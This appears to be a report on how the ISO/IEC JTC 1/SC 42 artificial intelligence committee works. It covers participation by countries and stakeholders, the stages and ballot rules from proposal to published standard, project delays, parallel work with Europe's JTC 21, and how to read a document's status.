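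Five can be identified. SC 42's lists from 2020 and 2024 name Chinese editors for TR 24372, ISO/IEC 5392, TS 8200 and a proposed framework for describing machine learning models, and the newspaper report adds ISO/IEC 5259-4, on data quality. The number is probably higher, since SC 42 has started many projects since 2024. But the total of 29 probably includes projects from several committees, because it also covers security, which is mainly SC 27's subject. If all 29 were SC 42's, China would have led more than a quarter of the roughly 100 documents that the committee had published or was developing in September 2025, which is hard to reconcile with its three of 35 editors' posts a year earlier. China may also count projects that it proposed or co-edited.

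### The criticism of unequal participation

Critics of international standards committees often say that companies and rich countries can afford to send more people to more meetings than civil society groups and poorer countries can. The editors' list supports the claim about countries, with the large exceptions of India and China. The claim about companies is harder to check because SC 42's published totals do not break down experts by employer.

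ISO's directory sorts participants into stakeholder categories. In 2025, ISO set up a task force to make these categories clearer and to revise its guidance, some of it dating from 2011, on attracting a broad range of stakeholders.

The liaison list shows only some of the interests involved. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law represent consumers, workers and civil society, and the Partnership on AI brings companies together with non-profit groups. These groups are a small minority of the 28 organisations on the list. Ten of the 28 are European institutions or associations, and none is a regional body from Africa, Asia or Latin America. Companies were also visible at the Sydney plenary, whose sponsors included Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, though sponsorship gave them no say over the texts.

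Some public criticism of AI standards concerns Europe's own committees, which write standards to support EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published in November, is about that process, so it isn't evidence about who attends SC 42.

SC 42 accepts part of the criticism. From 2024, its business plan listed engaging "additional interest categories such as consumer segments" as a challenge. In response, the committee cited its outreach, its growth in membership and the project from the OECD. It has also surveyed national bodies about their difficulties. In 2023 it backed a request to make the terminology standard free, which would help readers who cannot afford to buy standards.

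These measures have brought in more countries and more ideas, but they do little for people who cannot spare several hours a week to work on drafts. For example, SC 42 has held free open workshops twice a year, with speakers from start-ups, research and oversight bodies, and says that several projects began with ideas raised there. But attending a workshop does not give anyone a seat in a working group. In September 2025, SC 42 did not know whether ISO, IEC or both would produce future workshops, or in what format.

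## How a proposal becomes a published standard

An idea can pass through seven stages on its way to becoming an International Standard. This section describes the rules in the Directives that took effect in October 2026. Most of the examples are decisions SC 42 made under the previous rules, which had different deadlines but much the same stages.

ISO gives each stage a two-digit code, and a second pair of digits shows progress within it. For example, 10.20 means the ballot on a proposal has opened, and 10.60 means it has closed.

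| Code and document | Who acts | Time | Approval | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00, preliminary work item (PWI) | A working group or ad hoc group explores the subject | Up to 24 months | Committee decision to register it | Informal |
| 10, new work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens the ballot | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from five of those in favour | A negative vote needs a justification |
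| 20, working draft (WD) | Experts write the text | No fixed length | Consensus among the experts | The experts settle them |
| 30, committee draft (CD) | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks | Consensus among P-members, as judged by the chair | Every comment gets a reply |
| 40, draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Every comment gets a reply |
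| 50, final draft (FDIS) | All national bodies vote | 6 weeks | Same as for a DIS | Kept for the next review |
| 60, International Standard | The ISO and IEC offices publish | 6 weeks | No further vote | Corrections of errors only |
| 90, review | The committee confirms, revises, amends or withdraws the document | Within five years for a first edition | Committee decision | They inform the decision |

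The three ballots and the committee draft consultation take 38 weeks in total at their default lengths. Most of the remaining time before publication goes to writing the drafts and answering comments.

### Getting a project approved

The preliminary stage is optional. In April 2024 SC 42 registered a preliminary work item (PWI) on the reliability of AI systems, and six months later it sent the proposal to ballot. Other PWIs last longer, such as one on ethics that WG 3 kept open through several plenaries, even after it had led to a project. ISO and IEC now cancel any PWI that has not reached the proposal stage within 24 months. ISO set a transition deadline of April 2027 for PWIs that existed before the change.

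A proposal can come from a national body, another committee or a Category A liaison, among others. The proposer fills in a form, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline. The form must explain how the project fits the committee's business plan and how it will take account of gender.

To pass the ballot, a proposal needs enough votes in favour, and at least five of the P-members that vote for it must also nominate experts to work on the project. If it has enough votes but too few experts, its proposer can ask for a further four-week ballot to find more. Abstentions and negative votes without a justification do not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether a justification is valid.

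A proposal can continue after a failed ballot. ISO/IEC 42111, on "lightweight" AI systems that run on limited resources, needed a second NP ballot, which SC 42 agreed in April 2024 to hold, over an objection from the United States. In October, with Canada and Germany abstaining, SC 42 narrowed the project's scope to exclude the efficiency of model training, which WG 5 covers in a separate project, TS 42112. By September 2025, WG 5 counted 42111 among its existing projects.

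### Consensus without unanimity

ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned. The chair, in consultation with the committee manager, judges whether a committee has reached it. Both must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition. Opponents can appeal but have no veto. In formal ballots on a DIS or FDIS, however, only the voting thresholds matter.

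A project can advance without unanimity, as one of the disputed proposals in Versailles did. On 11 October 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to ballot a standard on the quality of generative AI output, although Australia, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States objected, and Austria, Brazil, Luxembourg and Switzerland abstained. ISO/IEC opened the ballot a month later. The proposal passed and became ISO/IEC 25590.

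If 30 P-members vote, defeating an NP takes 11 negative votes. If the project is approved, members that voted against it can still nominate experts and will have further chances to change or reject the text.

The start date of 25590 is less clear. *Guidance for output data quality of generative AI applications*, the project record of the German national body, DIN, gives 17 February 2025, two weeks after a twelve-week ballot would have closed. ISO/IEC dated the registration 3 February 2026, perhaps because the project had been registered again. The project was still at the working draft stage a year after the ballot.

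### From working draft to committee draft

Once SC 42 accepts a project, ISO lists it as an approved work item (AWI), and the experts begin a working draft. Progress depends on how much they contribute. According to Filip, WG 3 cancelled two meetings on ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers testing neural networks, because it had received too little material.

The committee draft (CD) stage is the main opportunity for national bodies to change the content. They comment on the draft but do not vote on it. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks of the deadline, and the working group usually discusses them at a comment resolution meeting. The group must answer every comment, though it need not accept any of them. If the secretariat wants to move ahead without a meeting, two P-members can force one by objecting.

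A project may go through several CDs before the chair finds consensus. If the chair is unsure whether consensus exists, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide. The chair can also skip the CD stage when the experts agree that the draft is mature. This saves months, but national bodies then see the text for the first time when they have to vote on it.

### A worked DIS vote

All national bodies can vote on a DIS, including O-members and those that do not belong to SC 42. The first test counts only P-members' votes, while the second counts votes from all national bodies. In both cases of the invented example below, 30 of SC 42's 49 P-members approve, 8 disapprove and 11 abstain, and six O-members also vote.

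| | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| O-members in favour | 4 | 0 |
| O-members against | 2 | 6 |
| P-members voting who approve (at least two-thirds needed) | 30 of 38, or 79% | 30 of 38, or 79% |
| Negative share of all votes (at most a quarter allowed) | 10 of 44, or 23% | 14 of 44, or 32% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

O-members can therefore defeat a draft that most P-members support. In this example, if only three O-members voted and all voted against, 11 of the 41 votes (27%) would be negative, enough to defeat the draft.

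A negative vote counts only if technical comments accompany it, which can also change the result. If four of the O-members opposing the second draft sent no technical comments, 10 of the remaining 40 votes would be negative, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass.

A national body can't make its approval of a DIS conditional on changes to the text. If it can't accept the draft as written, it has to vote against it and explain why. Some negative votes are therefore requests for a particular change, and the working group must try to resolve them.

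A DIS that passes without technical changes goes straight to publication. If the group makes technical changes, the chair usually sends the text out as an FDIS, but can instead order one more DIS ballot, lasting eight weeks. When a DIS fails, the chair can send a revised version out for another vote, return it to the CD stage or turn it into a draft Technical Specification. The committee can also cancel the project.

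At the FDIS stage, national bodies can approve or reject the text, but the working group may not make technical changes. Any comments are held until the next review.

### After publication

From May 2027, a system of "stability dates" will replace the current periodic "systematic reviews". A document's stability date is the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay the same. For a first edition, this is at most five years after publication, and each later confirmation can add up to 12 years. ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard, is due for review in 2027, and SC 42 asked WG 1 to plan an internal review 18 months ahead.

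A committee can start a revision earlier. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, in 2023, and work on a second edition began in March 2024. A revision needs a committee decision but no NP ballot, so it is easier to start than a new standard. If the revision widens the scope, two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree.

### Shorter paths for Technical Specifications and Technical Reports

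A Technical Specification (TS) also starts with an NP ballot, but the CD stage is optional and there is no DIS or FDIS. The draft, called a DTS, goes to an eight-week ballot in which only P-members' votes count, and two-thirds of those voting must approve it. If the working group makes technical changes afterwards, it must hold another ballot. TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, went through two DTS ballots. The second ended with 28 votes in favour, one against and 11 abstentions.

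A Technical Report (TR) is easier still to start. It needs only a simple majority and experts from enough P-members, with no NP ballot. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 registered a report on data profiles over an objection from France. The final eight-week ballot also requires only a simple majority. Changes that go beyond editing require another ballot, which lasts four weeks.

A committee can also publish a planned standard as a TS if it can't resolve the technical issues in time, or if the draft fails its DIS or FDIS vote. Two-thirds of the P-members voting must agree to convert the TS into an International Standard later.

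### How ISO/IEC 42001 was made

ISO/IEC 42001 took 50 months from first preparations to publication. SC 42 set up an advisory group to prepare for it at the Tokyo plenary in October 2019. WG 1 then drafted the standard, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. Between those dates, SC 42 held six plenaries online because of the pandemic and met in person only in Berlin and Vienna, both in 2023.

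The advisory work did not count towards the project's deadline. This is still true under the current rules, as a PWI can last two years before the time limit begins to run. A proposal for a management system standard such as 42001 also needs a separate justification. The date the project was approved is therefore a better basis than the first announcement for estimating when a standard will appear.

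When ISO/IEC 42001 was published, the requirements for bodies that certify organisations against it were still unfinished. They appeared 19 months later, in July 2025, as ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers who began work in between did so without them.

### Delays and the new deadline

Until October 2026, each project ran on a track of 18, 24 or 36 months. A committee could move a project to a longer track or ask for a nine-month extension. SC 42 often did both. At its two plenaries in 2024, it moved eight projects to different tracks, seven of them to 36 months, and supported two nine-month extensions. TS 17847, on verifying and validating AI systems, got a longer track in April and an extension that October.

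The United Kingdom objected to the extension of ISO/IEC 42102, a taxonomy of AI methods and capabilities, and to the longer track for ISO/IEC 25059. Japan objected to giving TR 18988, on AI in health informatics, more time.

Some delays had little to do with technical disagreement. Administrative problems at the CD stage delayed ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, by about two months. TS 6254, on explainability, stalled after a comment meeting ended in strong consensus, because the group still had to make complicated changes and fix editorial problems. SC 42 had planned to publish it by the end of 2023. An extension moved its limit date to November 2024, but it was not published until September 2025.

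Under the new rules, every project except a PWI must reach the approval stage within 36 months, and a planned International Standard must be out for its DIS vote at least six months before that. ISO and IEC cancel late projects automatically. An International Standard or an amendment to one can have one extension of up to 12 months, but a TS or TR gets none. The change matters to SC 42 because it usually dealt with delays by moving projects to a longer track, and there is none for a project that starts with 36 months.

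### Parallel ballots with Europe

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. ISO and CEN can develop a document together under the Vienna Agreement to avoid producing two texts on the same subject. One organisation leads, and the members of both vote on the same draft in parallel. IEC and CENELEC can cooperate in a similar way under the Frankfurt Agreement.

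For example, ISO/IEC (2025) marked the draft generative AI amendment to the terminology standard for parallel processing with CEN. SIST (2025), the Slovenian national body, put it out for public enquiry as a draft European text from September to November 2025. A European national body thus deals with the same text twice, as a member of ISO and as a member of CEN, and the two organisations count their votes separately.

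The TS 22440 series, on functional safety, involves SC 42, IEC's SC 65A and CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21. In April 2024 SC 42 split the series into requirements, guidance and examples, with publication due in April 2026. In September 2025 it was still planning the committee draft and a joint ballot on the draft technical specification for the following 12 months, and publication had moved to the 36-month part of the plan. A single text accepted by all three committees would save manufacturers from reconciling competing specifications, but a delay in one committee can hold up the others.

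Cooperation has also caused practical problems. SC 42 moved TS 12791 to a 36-month track so that it could hold the second ballot with JTC 21. WG 3 had to take the transparency standard out of ISO's online drafting system because the system did not support parallel ballots with CEN. JTC 21 started the project on AI-enhanced nudging, ISO/IEC 25029, and when ISO took the lead, staff had to transfer the draft by hand and the records named the wrong editor.

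SC 42's 2025 business plan still lists applying the two agreements among its challenges. Part of the difficulty may be that each agreement covers one pair of organisations, while JTC 1 and JTC 21 each have two parent organisations.

A standard adopted in Europe has legal effect under the AI Act only after the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard can then presume that they meet the Act's requirements. In 2024, Filip listed among WG 3's key issues the need for standards with verifiable requirements that suit this purpose.

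### What a document's status means

The stage code is often more informative than the label. In October 2025, ISO (2025) listed an SC 42 document on language data as "PWI TS 26320", but its code, 10.00, showed that it had reached the proposal stage. ISO lists TS 42119-8, on assessing generative AI systems that produce text, as an "Approved Work Item". That label means that SC 42 has agreed to write the document, not that it has approved the content.

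A CD is a good guide to a document's subject and structure, but building a compliance programme on its individual clauses is risky because national bodies have yet to vote on them. A DIS is firm enough for planning, such as comparing a company's procedures with the likely requirements. But its cover is marked "subject to change", and a supplier should not claim to conform to it as if it were a published standard. The technical content of an FDIS is final unless the vote fails.

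An International Standard or a Technical Specification (TS) can contain requirements that a contract may cite. A TS may have been published because the subject was still developing or because members could not agree on a full standard, and it is worth finding out which. A Technical Report (TR) is useful only for background and terminology. The code 90.92 means the committee has decided to revise a document, but the current edition remains valid until the new one replaces it.
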